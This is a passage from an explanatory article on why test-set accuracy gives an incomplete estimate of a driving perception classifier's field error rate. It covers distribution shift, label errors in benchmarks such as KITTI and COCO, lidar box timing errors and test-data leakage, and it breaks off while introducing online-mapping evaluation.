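# Why test-set accuracy is an incomplete estimate of a perception classifier's reliability in the field

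## What a test score measures and what it leaves uncertain

A perception classifier is software that assigns sensor data, such as a camera image or a radar return, to one of a fixed set of classes, like "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Automated vehicles use these classifiers to identify what is around them before other software plans how to drive. Engineers build most of them with supervised machine learning. They collect recordings, people label the recordings with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels. The engineers keep part of the labelled data out of training as a test set. Test-set accuracy is the share of the test set on which the model's output matches the label. A model that matches 950 labels out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 95% and a measured error rate of 5%.

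A manufacturer or regulator needs a different number, the field error rate. This is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong in actual use, judged by the true state of the world rather than by a label. Regulators already want more than a test score for the vehicle as a whole. According to UN News (2026), the new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

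In their 2018 position paper *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay describe test accuracy as "one observable quantity" from which to estimate a classifier's overall uncertainty in the field. They write that the estimate must also account for other factors, including the quality of the test set and its representativeness, meaning how closely the frequency of conditions in the test set matches their frequency in the field.

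### Why "uncertainty" and not "accuracy"

This section takes the term "uncertainty" from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's standard handbook, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core of the GUM, defines accuracy as the closeness of a result to a true value of the thing measured, and calls it a qualitative concept. Putting a number on that closeness would require knowing the true value, which would make the measurement unnecessary. Uncertainty is a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured, given the result. An engineer can work it out from repeated readings, calibration records and knowledge of the instrument. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023)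 defines uncertainty more plainly as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring.

In machine learning, "accuracy" measures how often a classifier's outputs agree with a set of labels. Czarnecki states in the slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* that this accuracy holds only for the test set and that true accuracy is unknowable.

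The paper adopts both the word and the discipline that comes with it. The GUM calls for identifying every significant source of uncertainty, random or systematic. Random error tends to shrink as observations accumulate. Systematic error does not, but anyone who recognises its cause can apply a correction, which will itself be somewhat uncertain. For example, an engineer who knows that her test set has too few night images can give them more weight, but she will be unsure how much. JCGM also warns that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, a warning that applies closely to test scores.

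The analogy between perception and metrology is looser than the paper suggests. The exact length of a bar is unknowable, but somebody could have walked over and checked whether a person stood on a crossing. Perception still resembles metrology in that nobody knows the true state when the vehicle must act, which is enough to justify estimating uncertainty. The GUM is also mainly about quantities with essentially one value, whereas a field error rate describes a whole stream of inputs. The handbook allows for this by treating the quantities that describe a distribution as the things to measure when the phenomenon is itself a distribution.

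### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle whose corners are the real-world situation, the sensory data, and the concept. Their example of a concept is the pedestrian, a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, with attributes such as pose and activity. The concept's meaning leads from the word to the situations that contain a pedestrian. Perception goes the other way, from the situation to the concept. Sensors turn the scene into data, which an algorithm then interprets.

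Perceptual uncertainty is limited knowledge of the true state of the world after perception has given its output. For example, a pedestrian may be standing still, but the data leave both "standing" and "walking slowly" credible. A probability distribution over the possible states can express this uncertainty, but many classifiers return only one answer. If such a classifier was wrong on 5% of test cases, an engineer may give its next answer a 5% chance of being wrong. This inference depends on the new case resembling the test cases.

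Supervised learning involves two triangles, one for development and one for operation. The development triangle has a necessarily partial set of example situations, recordings of them, and human labellers. The operational triangle has whatever situations the vehicle meets, and no labellers. The paper assumes that the trained model does not learn in use, so the model is the same in both, but the situations and the physical sensors may differ.

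### Seven factors and one pedestrian

Suppose a man in a dark coat pushes a bicycle across an unlit road on a wet night. He is sixty metres ahead, a parked van hides his legs, and the classifier returns "no pedestrian". The paper lists seven influence factors, meaning things in the data, labels, sensors, model or surroundings that change perceptual uncertainty. Any of them could have contributed to this miss.

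Conceptual uncertainty (F1) is doubt about what the class includes. By the definition above, the man is a pedestrian because he is not riding. A labeller who thinks of anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist will label him as one, and developers who are unsure may never collect such scenes. Expert review and statistics on how often labellers disagree can both expose the problem. The GUM gives a parallel example of measuring a steel bar. The definition of the bar's length must state a temperature and a pressure if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but can omit them if the nearest millimetre is enough. Similarly, borderline pedestrians hardly matter to an engineer looking for an error rate near 10%, but they matter a great deal to one looking for 0.1%.

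Development coverage (F2) is the degree to which the training and test situations cover the concept and conditions in the specification. For example, the developers may have no recordings of people pushing bicycles in the dark. In the published sentence on this factor, perceptual uncertainty is "reduced" when relevant situations are missing or too few, but the word should be "increased". F2 also combines training and test coverage, which affect the score differently. If such scenes are missing only from the training data, the model does badly on them and its test score falls, but if they are also missing from the test set, the same weakness does not affect the score. Extra labels for lighting, clothing or occlusion let developers count the situations they have, but finding relevant situations that nobody thought to specify requires extensive testing and data collection in the field.

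The van, the distance and the darkness contribute to situation uncertainty (F3), which limits what any observer could tell about the man. In his slides, Czarnecki lists measurable proxies for these factors, including range, occlusion, illumination and clutter, and proposes comparing them with test accuracy to judge whether the data cover enough. Sensor properties (F4) limit the information further, so at sixty metres the man may fill a few dozen noisy pixels. A person must then label the same recording, which adds labelling uncertainty (F5). Labellers may not know the concept well, may be unable to see the man, or may click on the wrong thing.

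Model uncertainty (F6) is doubt about what the model has learned and what it will decide. It depends on the model's type and capacity, the training data and the training procedure, and a confidence estimate at run time can partly indicate it. Operational domain uncertainty (F7) is doubt about whether the training data adequately reflected what the vehicle encounters and whether its sensors match those used in development. A knock to the camera bracket, for example, could create a mismatch. The paper suggests measuring this factor with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. An autoencoder trained on the development images will reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, so the frequency of poor reconstructions in operation roughly measures how often the vehicle encounters unfamiliar images.

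Czarnecki and Salay's list of factors is a good checklist, but no more than that. They ran no experiment, did not quantify the factors and offered no rule for combining them, and they named systematic measurement of them as a next step. Seven years later, *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) still found no unifying framework for identifying and sorting the causes of perceptual failure. It proposes sorting them by whether they come from the perceiving system itself, the environment or the target.

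### Design domain, target domain and shift

Coverage is the share of the specified conditions, or combinations of them, that appear in the test set at least once. In driving, the specification is the operational design domain (ODD). FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists time of day, type of road, geographic area, traffic and weather as typical dimensions.

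The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions that the system may encounter on the road. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) and BSI (2023), the British standards body, both distinguish it from the ODD and note that it may include conditions outside the ODD, although the taxonomy entry for the ODD lists the two terms as synonyms. For example, if engineers design a motorway system for dry and rainy weather and a customer drives it over a mountain pass in snow, the snow is in the TOD but outside the ODD. A test set limited to the ODD will contain no snow, however complete it is, but the field error rate will include any errors the system makes on the pass. Even within the ODD, a test set can cover a condition without reflecting how often it occurs. A test set with 50 rainy night scenes among 10,000 covers rain at night, but it does not represent a region where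 one hour of driving in ten takes place in those conditions.

Here, a distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions of the test data and the field data, since that is the comparison that matters when interpreting a test score. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it as a difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and notes that other authors compare training with testing. Developers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. The paper notes that such a split often ensures that the two sets have identical distributions. Comparing them therefore cannot show how the whole collection differs from the field data.

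The joint distribution of the input $x$ and the correct label $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$. Three kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift**: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not. The developers recorded mostly by day and the customers drive mostly by night. Dark images become more common, while the right label for any given image stays the same.
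- **Label shift**: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. The vehicle moves from a city centre to a suburb where pedestrians are rare but look the same.
- **Concept shift**: $P(y\mid x)$ changes. A revised specification moves people on electric scooters from "pedestrian" to "rider", so the same image now needs another label.

Concept shift can also occur without any change in how the classes are defined. A blurred upright shape at dusk may usually be a bollard in one town and a person in another, so the best label depends on information outside the image.

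A shift between test and field conditions can lower a classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier misses 8% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes. On a test set with equal numbers of pedestrian scenes and empty scenes, its error rate is 4.5%. In a field where one scene in fifty contains a pedestrian, the rate is 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%, although the classifier still misses 8% of pedestrians. Developers often create this kind of shift on purpose. *Classifier uncertainty*, a paper in PeerJ Computer Science, describes medical test sets that contain a far higher proportion of patients with the condition than the general population does, because otherwise there would be too few positive cases to study.

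### Three terms between the score and the field

The gap between a test score and the field error rate splits into parts that different people can investigate with different methods. Let $s$ be the measured error rate, the share of test cases on which the output and the recorded label disagree. Behind the test set is a population: all the cases that the engineers might have collected in the same way. Let $e_L$ be the classifier's error rate on that whole population, judged against the labels that the same labelling process would record. Let $e_T$ be its error rate on the same population, judged by the truth, and let $e_F$ be the field error rate. Adding and subtracting $e_T$ and $e_L$ gives

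$$e_F - s = (e_F - e_T) + (e_T - e_L) + (e_L - s).$$

The shift term, $e_F - e_T$, is the effect of changing the population while still judging by the truth. The label term, $e_T - e_L$, is the effect of judging by recorded labels instead of the truth, on the same population. The sampling term, $e_L - s$, is the effect of testing on a limited number of cases instead of the whole population. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any classifier. A positive total means the error rate is higher in the field than on the test set.

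Survey statisticians break down error in much the same way. Gruber and colleagues describe the total survey error framework, which traces the errors that arise during data production and divides them into representation and measurement errors. Shift and sampling error belong to representation, and label error belongs to measurement. The seven factors also map onto these three terms, though unevenly. Operational domain uncertainty and gaps in the test set contribute to the shift term, while conceptual and labelling uncertainty contribute to the label term. Situation, sensor and model mostly determine how high the error rates are, and they make field accuracy differ from test accuracy only where the conditions differ, as with the knocked camera. No factor corresponds to the sampling term; the closest match is the remark under F2 about having too few situations.

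In an example with invented numbers, a classifier sorts images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and it is wrong on 2% of day images and 12% of night images. In the test population, 10% of images were taken at night, so $e_T$ = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%. In the field, 30% were taken at night, so $e_F$ = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.0%. The shift term is +2.0 percentage points.

Suppose each team tests on 2,000 images and 2% of the recorded labels are wrong. The effect on $e_L$, the error rate measured against those labels, depends on which labels are wrong. If the labellers make mistakes at random, the model's output and the label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so a model with a true error rate of 3% has $e_L$ = 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.88%. If the labellers miss the same dark figures as the model, every wrong label is on an image that the model also gets wrong.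 The output and label then agree on those images, so the errors aren't counted and $e_L$ is 3.0% − 2.0% = 1.0%.

| Invented figures | Labellers slip at random | Labellers miss what the model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Field error rate, $e_F$ | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| True error rate on the test population, $e_T$ | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| Error rate against recorded labels, $e_L$ | 4.88% | 1.00% |
| Measured rate, $s$ | 5.00% (100 errors) | 0.90% (18 errors) |
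| Shift term | +2.00 points | +2.00 points |
| Label term | −1.88 points | +2.00 points |
| Sampling term | −0.12 points | +0.10 points |
| Total gap, $e_F - s$ | 0.00 points | +4.10 points |

The team with the careless labellers reports the right error rate only by luck, because random labelling mistakes made the classifier look worse by almost as much as the easy daytime images made it look better. If the team corrects its labels, its measured error rate will fall to about 3%, two points below the true rate in the field, so the better test set will give a worse estimate. JCGM observes that a measurement with a large uncertainty can still be very close to the true value without anyone being able to know it. The other team's classifier is wrong in the field more than five times as often as its score suggests, and no one could tell from the score alone whether the team has a good classifier.

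### What a confidence interval covers

Only the sampling term has a textbook formula. Suppose that the $n$ test cases are independent draws from the test population and that the engineers fixed the model before they looked at them. The number of disagreements then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, with probability $e_L$ on each trial. The measured rate $s$ has mean $e_L$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{e_L(1-e_L)/n}$. Putting $s$ in place of the unknown $e_L$ gives the usual approximate 95% confidence interval,

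$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For 100 errors in 2,000 cases, the 95% interval is 5.0% ± 0.96 points, or roughly 4.0% to 6.0%. For 18 errors, it is roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. If the team repeatedly drew fresh test sets from the same population, about 95% of such intervals would contain $e_L$. The interval does not account for the shift term or the label term. The second team's interval lies far below the field error rate of 5%, but the statistics are correct because the interval contains the 1.0% that it estimates.

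With very few errors the approximation breaks down, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. A better method still leaves considerable uncertainty. *Classifier uncertainty* reports on a method for judging the purity of cocaine that recognised all 26 high-purity samples in its test. The paper's 95% interval for the method's true recognition rate on such samples runs from 89% to almost 100%. This interval is Bayesian and starts from the assumption that every rate is equally plausible, then updates on the results. A classical calculation gives a similar result, since a classifier with a true recognition rate of 89% would get all 26 right about one time in twenty. The paper also collected 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, each tested on between 8 and 350 samples, and found that the original publications had quantified the uncertainty for only one.

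Even for the sampling term, the formula is valid only if the test cases are independent. JCGM cautions that the usual standard deviation of a mean may be inappropriate when observations are correlated, and 2,000 video frames from a handful of drives are strongly correlated. Leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model through its training data, introduces bias instead. The errors no longer scatter around $e_L$, and $s$ tends to be too low.

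More data of the same kind would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the error rate in the field. If the second team tested on 200,000 images and again found disagreements on about 1% of them, its interval would run from about 0.96% to 1.04%, while the classifier would still get 5% of its inputs wrong on the road.

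## Errors in the test labels

The label term in the decomposition above is the effect of scoring against labels rather than the truth. It depends on how many labels are wrong and, even more, on whether the classifier is wrong about the same cases.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers. Let $e$ be its true error rate, $n$ the share of labels that are wrong, and $c$ the share of cases in which both are wrong. With only two answers available, two wrong ones must agree, so the output and the label differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. The classifier alone is wrong in $e-c$ of cases and the label alone in $n-c$, which gives a measured error rate of

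$$m = e + n - 2c.$$

If the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, then $c = en$ and $m = e + n(1-2e)$. A classifier with a true error rate of 2%, tested on labels of which 3% are wrong, has a measured error rate of 2% + 3% × 0.96 = 4.88%. In about 60% of those counted errors, the classifier was right and the label was wrong. The earlier example, with a true error rate of 3% and 2% of labels wrong, gave the same 4.88%, so it is impossible to tell from the score whether the classifier or the labels need work.

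If the errors are not independent, the same two error rates can give a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 5%. The measured rate is 5% if the classifier and the labeller never err on the same case, which makes $c$ zero. It is 1% if every classifier error falls on a wrong label, which makes $c$ 2%.

An engineer who knows the label error rate $n$, and has reason to believe that the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, can calculate the true error rate $e$ from the measured rate $m$: $e = (m-n)/(1-2n)$. But a small error in $n$ can change the result substantially. With a measured rate of 4.88%, a label error rate of 2% implies a true rate of 3.0%, while a label error rate of 4% implies 1.0%. The estimate becomes proportionally more sensitive to $n$ as classifiers improve. Under independence, $m$ can't be lower than $n$, apart from sampling error, so a classifier that disagrees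 with the labels less often than the labels are wrong must share some of their errors.

Usually nobody knows $n$ either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking a two-class model's stated confidence when several error-prone annotators have labelled each example. If each annotator's error rates are known, a correction can account for them. If they aren't, the labels reflect both the annotators' errors and the true class proportions, and may not be enough to determine either. In that case the paper's method assumes, among other things, that annotators err independently of one another given the true class. This is a strong assumption for road scenes, where a figure in the dark is hard for every annotator to see.

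### Why shared habits flatter a model

Random label errors do little harm in training because they contain no pattern for a network to learn. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which neural networks performed well even when randomly assigned labels outnumbered the original ones by 100 to 1. In a test set, however, random errors make a good model look worse than it is.

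The same paper notes that real labellers' errors tend to depend on features of the particular input rather than being random, and cites estimates that 1–5% of labels in common benchmarks are wrong, with some estimates as high as 20%. Suppose that labellers often skip people who are sitting on the ground. The training labels omit these people, so the model learns that a seated figure is not a pedestrian. The test labels omit them too, so the model's misses count as correct. In the formula, $c$ rises and the measured error rate falls, although the model has become worse.

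*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives some idea, for text data, of how much the pattern of label errors matters. Its training and test labels came from the same generator, so they carried the same kind of error. A second labeller, a model from a different family, agreed with the test label on 96.5% of 1,065 items, and the disagreements tended to fall where the tested model erred. Interpolating between runs with different amounts of label noise, the paper estimated that 3.5% of random errors would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, while 3.5% of errors between easily confused classes would lower it by 1.3 points. The two labellers agreed with each other on 89% of the items counted as the tested model's mistakes, so most of those mistakes were probably real. Two labellers can make the same mistake, though, and road images offer more opportunities for that than short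 messages do.

### Re-annotating four benchmarks

Researchers long paid more attention to wrong labels in training data than in test data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a statistical method called confident learning to find suspect test labels in many kinds of dataset, then had crowd workers check them. This approach can only find errors among the labels that a model flags. Relabeling the images is a stronger check.

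Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this for four datasets that researchers use to test object detectors. A detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and name its class. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. The work took three rounds of small tasks and a clean-up:

- **Points.** For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked every object that might belong to the class. Each saw the earlier points and added what was missing, with instructions to mark doubtful objects too.
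- **Boxes.** Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object.
- **Classes.** At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Some boxes, including ambiguous ones, received 22, 33 or even 44 answers.
- **Clean-up.** Experts merged duplicate boxes, and a statistical correction reduced the annotators' tendency to accept whatever class the task proposed.

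The team paid for 5,000 hours of annotation. Annotators followed the same procedure except in the Cityscapes training images, where they kept the original boxes and only added to them.

Three experts then checked 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) and counted the visible objects that each set of labels had missed. The figures in the last column of the table come instead from comparing the old labels with the new ones. They include a missing object only if it is at least 40 pixels tall and at least 80% of annotators' weighted answers supported its class.

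| Dataset | Labelled objects, old → new | Missing from old labels | Missing from new labels | Missing under the stricter filter, relative to old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 → 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 → 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 → 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 → 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

Much of KITTI's 41.5% reflects a decision by the dataset's makers rather than carelessness. They marked some areas of their images as "don't care" regions and did not label individual objects there, but the experts counted every visible object, including those in these regions. The stricter filter finds only 961 missing objects, or 2.4% of the original number of labels. Excluding the "don't care" regions leaves 397 objects by the paper's counts, or about 1%.

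Which of these figures is appropriate depends on what an engineer wants to measure. An engineer can use something like the 1% to judge how well a detector finds nearby cars, but can't use KITTI's original labels to measure how often it misses anything visible on the road, because a vehicle in traffic will also encounter the objects in the "don't care" regions.

The COCO figures are harder to reconcile, because the new labels contain 40% more objects, yet the experts judged that the original labels missed only 13.1%. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels contain about 10.3. The paper doesn't explain the difference. COCO often has a single box around a crowd of people or a pile of fruit, and the experts may have treated some of these groups as already labelled.

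The new labels are also incomplete. The team reviewed boxes that appeared only in the old labels and judged that more than 93% of those in Pascal VOC belonged in the dataset. Adding the confirmed boxes back cut the new labels' missing rate from 9.3% to 7.2% for Pascal VOC and from 6.1% to 3.6% for COCO.

Wrong classes were much rarer than missing objects. An expert checked 200 original labels from each of the four datasets and found that 15 of the 800 were certainly wrong. The datasets are therefore fairly clean for testing a classifier that only names objects in boxes it is given. Missing labels matter when the classifier must decide whether a pedestrian is present, because each one amounts to a wrong "no pedestrian" label, and they are common.

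### What happened to the scores

Missing labels can inflate the share of objects a detector appears to find, and they cause correct detections to be counted as false alarms. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 pedestrians, of which the labellers marked 800. A detector finds 760 of the marked pedestrians and 80 of the other 200. Its measured detection rate is 95%, although it found only 84% of all the pedestrians. The 80 unmarked pedestrians it found are counted as false alarms.

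Penquitt and colleagues measured the net effect on six detectors by scoring each one on the old labels and on the new labels that had at least 80% support. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many labelled objects a detector finds with how many of its detections match a label.

| Dataset | Grounding DINO | YOLOv8-World | OWL-ViT | RT-DETR-L | YOLOv8-L | Faster R-CNN |
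|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 47.1 → 43.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 80.0 → 73.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 | 52.8 → 49.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 61.2 → 55.6 |
| KITTI | 29.2 → 39.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 | 9.3 → 9.6 | 78.5 → 27.3 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 65.3 → 26.7 |
| Cityscapes | 34.2 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 35.9 → 41.0 |

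Every score fell on COCO and Pascal VOC, mostly by four to seven points. Small objects account for most of the fall on COCO, where Grounding DINO's score dropped from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects but barely changed on large ones. Every score rose on Cityscapes, and the team attributes this to the added objects and the removal of uncertain labels.

On COCO and Pascal VOC, only detectors close together in the ranking change places, which supports the paper's conclusion that the ranking stays largely stable while the absolute scores change. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO moves from fourth to first. Imperfect labels therefore often do little harm when choosing between two similar models, but they matter more when estimating the field error rate, which depends on the absolute scores.

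KITTI also offers the clearest sign of labeling habits shared between training and test data. The first three detectors in the table, which can look for any object a user names, had not trained on KITTI, and their scores rose with the new labels. The other three had trained on KITTI's own labels, and their scores fell by between 39 and 51 points. Part of that fall came from counting objects in "don't care" regions, which these detectors had learned to ignore. But RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. Small, distant objects can't explain a fall on large ones, so the trained detectors had probably also learned KITTI's particular way of drawing boxes or assigning classes. Their high scores on the original labels therefore measured both how well they detected objects and how well they had learned KITTI's conventions.

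### Boxes in the wrong place

Some label errors come from the sensor's timing, and extra annotators would not catch them. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) studied the three-dimensional boxes that labellers fit around vehicles in lidar data in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. In these data, all the boxes in one scan share a single reference time. If a labeller fits a box neatly to points recorded 30 milliseconds later, the box sits almost a metre ahead of where the car was at the reference time.

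The team wrote a program that moves the boxes to satisfy two main conditions: they must follow a path that a real vehicle could drive, and they must fit the lidar points after the program has shifted those points to the reference time. The team ran it on ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. Some original boxes were as much as 2.5 metres out of place. The errors lay mainly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with the object's speed, as the timing explanation predicts. They were as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones.

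To measure how such errors affect a score, the team added random position errors of the size found in Argoverse 2 to that dataset's validation labels, then retested VoxelNeXt, a published detector, without changing it. Average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and the average distance between predicted and labelled positions grew from 0.46 to 0.65 metres. The benchmark's combined score fell by 4.3 points, far more than the 0.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had led the previous best detector, FSD.

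This experiment shows that the score is sensitive to misplaced boxes, but not how far the original score was from the truth. The injected errors were random, whereas the real boxes in Argoverse 2 tend to be too far forward, because its lidar points all come from the 100 milliseconds after the reference time. A detector trained on such boxes may learn to place its own too far forward, which would raise its score on test labels with the same error. The ten Argoverse 2 sequences were also the fastest in the dataset, so the errors in typical city traffic are probably smaller. Measuring the effect on the original score directly would require correcting whole datasets and retraining detectors on them, which the team leaves for later.

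### Mistakes, ambiguity and soft labels

Labellers can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. A second look will correct an accidental click on "car" instead of "van", but it won't help when a blurred shape could be a person or a post, because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell. Only a clearer definition will settle the earlier example of the man pushing his bicycle.

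A soft label records such disagreement by giving each class a probability based on the annotators' answers. If nine of eleven annotators choose "pedestrian", one chooses "rider" and one can't tell, the soft label for "pedestrian" is about 0.82. Eleven answers give only a rough estimate. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, found that the 95% confidence interval for such a label was on average 0.41 wide with 11 answers and 0.24 wide with about 48.

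The 2026 study showed annotators a proposed class for each box, which biased some of their answers. When a sample of the same objects was shown without a proposal, support for the proposed class was 7 points lower in Pascal VOC and almost 17 points lower for COCO's kitchen objects, but KITTI showed no such effect. The statistical correction removed about half of the bias where it was large. Asking without a proposal would have avoided the bias, but it took about twice as long.

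Most tests still need a definite answer for each object, so somebody has to choose how much agreement is enough. In the same 1,497 KITTI images, Penquitt and colleagues (2025) found anywhere from 42 to 683 pedestrians missing from the original labels, which contained 896, depending on the minimum size, the required level of agreement and whether "don't care" regions counted. Dropping the ambiguous objects makes the test easier than real driving, where a vehicle still has to respond to them.

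Soft labels let researchers keep such cases and score a detector on how well its uncertainty matches people's. In the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues, the detectors did poorly at this. Even when they had found a COCO object correctly, their class probabilities differed from the annotators' at least twice as much as two groups of annotators typically differed from each other.

A soft label still records what people concluded from an image. If a parked van and deep shadow hide a pedestrian, eleven annotators may all answer that nobody is there, and the soft label will assign a probability of 1 to the wrong answer. The field error rate depends on whether the pedestrian was there, and to determine that, annotators need other evidence, such as later frames in which the pedestrian steps out or data from another sensor.

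### What automatic checks find and miss

Re-annotating everything is expensive, so several methods use a model to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Most run a detector on the labelled images and look for conflicts between its output and the labels. Penquitt and colleagues tested three such methods on the real errors from their re-annotation. Simply reviewing the detections that match no label, starting with the most confident, worked better than all three methods on every dataset. At its best setting, this rule found between 44% and 62% of the label errors, depending on the dataset, and between 28% and 57% of its suggestions were right. Reviewing every unmatched detection would find nearly all the errors, but at best about one suggestion in fifty would be correct. Earlier evaluations had mostly used artificial errors, which are evidently easier to find than real ones.

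Vision-language models can do some of the reviewing. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to find conflicts in KITTI and then a vision-language model to check whether each label was correct. When errors were added artificially, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes it was shown but only 59% of the shifted boxes. A small Llama model caught 14% of the shifted boxes at first and 90% after training on examples with explanations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge positions better. Among KITTI's original labels, the system flagged 71 as suspicious, of which 39 were wrong, mainly labels on objects completely hidden from the camera.

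Automatic cleaning can also remove correct labels. In the same study, the best version removed 696 of 758 artificial errors from the test data, along with 46 correct labels. The team notes that these correct labels were often for rare or difficult cases. Removing such cases from a test set raises the score by making the test easier. Human review can also add errors. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, low-quality human relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

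A search for conflicts between a model's output and the labels can't find an error that both share. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset repeats a labelling error consistently, the detector may learn the error and never flag it. A detector trained on different data helps, but only where it doesn't make the same error.

Correcting only the conflicts can even make the estimate worse. The earlier classifier has a true error rate of 2%, and 3% of the labels are wrong. If the classifier and the labels share the same errors on 1.5% of cases, the measured error rate is 2% + 3% − 3% = 2%, which happens to be right. If a perfect reviewer then examines every conflict and corrects the wrong labels, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, the share of cases in which the classifier was wrong and the label was right. The review halves the share of wrong labels, but the measured error rate is now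 a quarter of the true one.

The remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases in which the classifier and the label agree. In this example, 1,000 such cases would contain about 15 shared errors, enough to show that the 0.5% is far too low. However, to recognise these errors, the reviewers would need something the original labellers didn't have, such as more time, a clearer definition, the neighbouring frames or a second sensor.

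## Test data that are not independent

The binomial interval described earlier assumes that the test cases are independent draws and that the engineers fixed the model before looking at them. Road data often meet neither condition, even when every label is right. Leakage from the training data into the test set makes the score too high. If the test frames come from a small number of drives, the score may be unbiased, but the interval around it is too narrow. If engineers compare many models on one test set and keep the best, that model's score is partly due to luck.

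### Near-duplicates and shared streets

Leakage between training and test sets is easy to introduce when the data come from video. The public driving dataset nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 sequences of about 40 labelled frames each, half a second apart. If an engineer shuffled all the frames and put 70% into training, a typical test frame would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that the frame just before or just after it was in the training set. Neighbouring frames may show the same pedestrian on the same kerb, so a model that has memorised the training frame can get the test frame right without having learned much about pedestrians in general.

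In nuScenes, each sequence is kept within one set, but the vehicles drove the same streets repeatedly, and the dataset covers only about 5 square kilometres. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 79.4% of its validation frames and 85.5% of its test frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame. (Developers use a validation set to tune a model and a test set for the final measurement.) For Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, the shares are 45.0% and 41.9%.

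Near-duplicates of training frames in the test set push the measured error rate $s$ below $e_L$, the rate on the whole test population, because a fresh drive would contain no such frames. If the test set only shares streets with the training data, $s$ can still be a fair estimate of $e_L$, because a fresh drive on those streets would pass the same places. When customers drive elsewhere, any resulting difference in error rate belongs to the shift term. For a robotaxi that serves only streets in its training data, a test on those streets may be the right one.

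### Testing map models on new streets

Lilja and colleagues studied online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around a vehicle from its current sensor data, without a stored map. The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP), adapted from object detection. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from a true line, roughly the average gap between the two, is below a threshold. mAP is the mean of the average precision across thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and across the three kinds of line.

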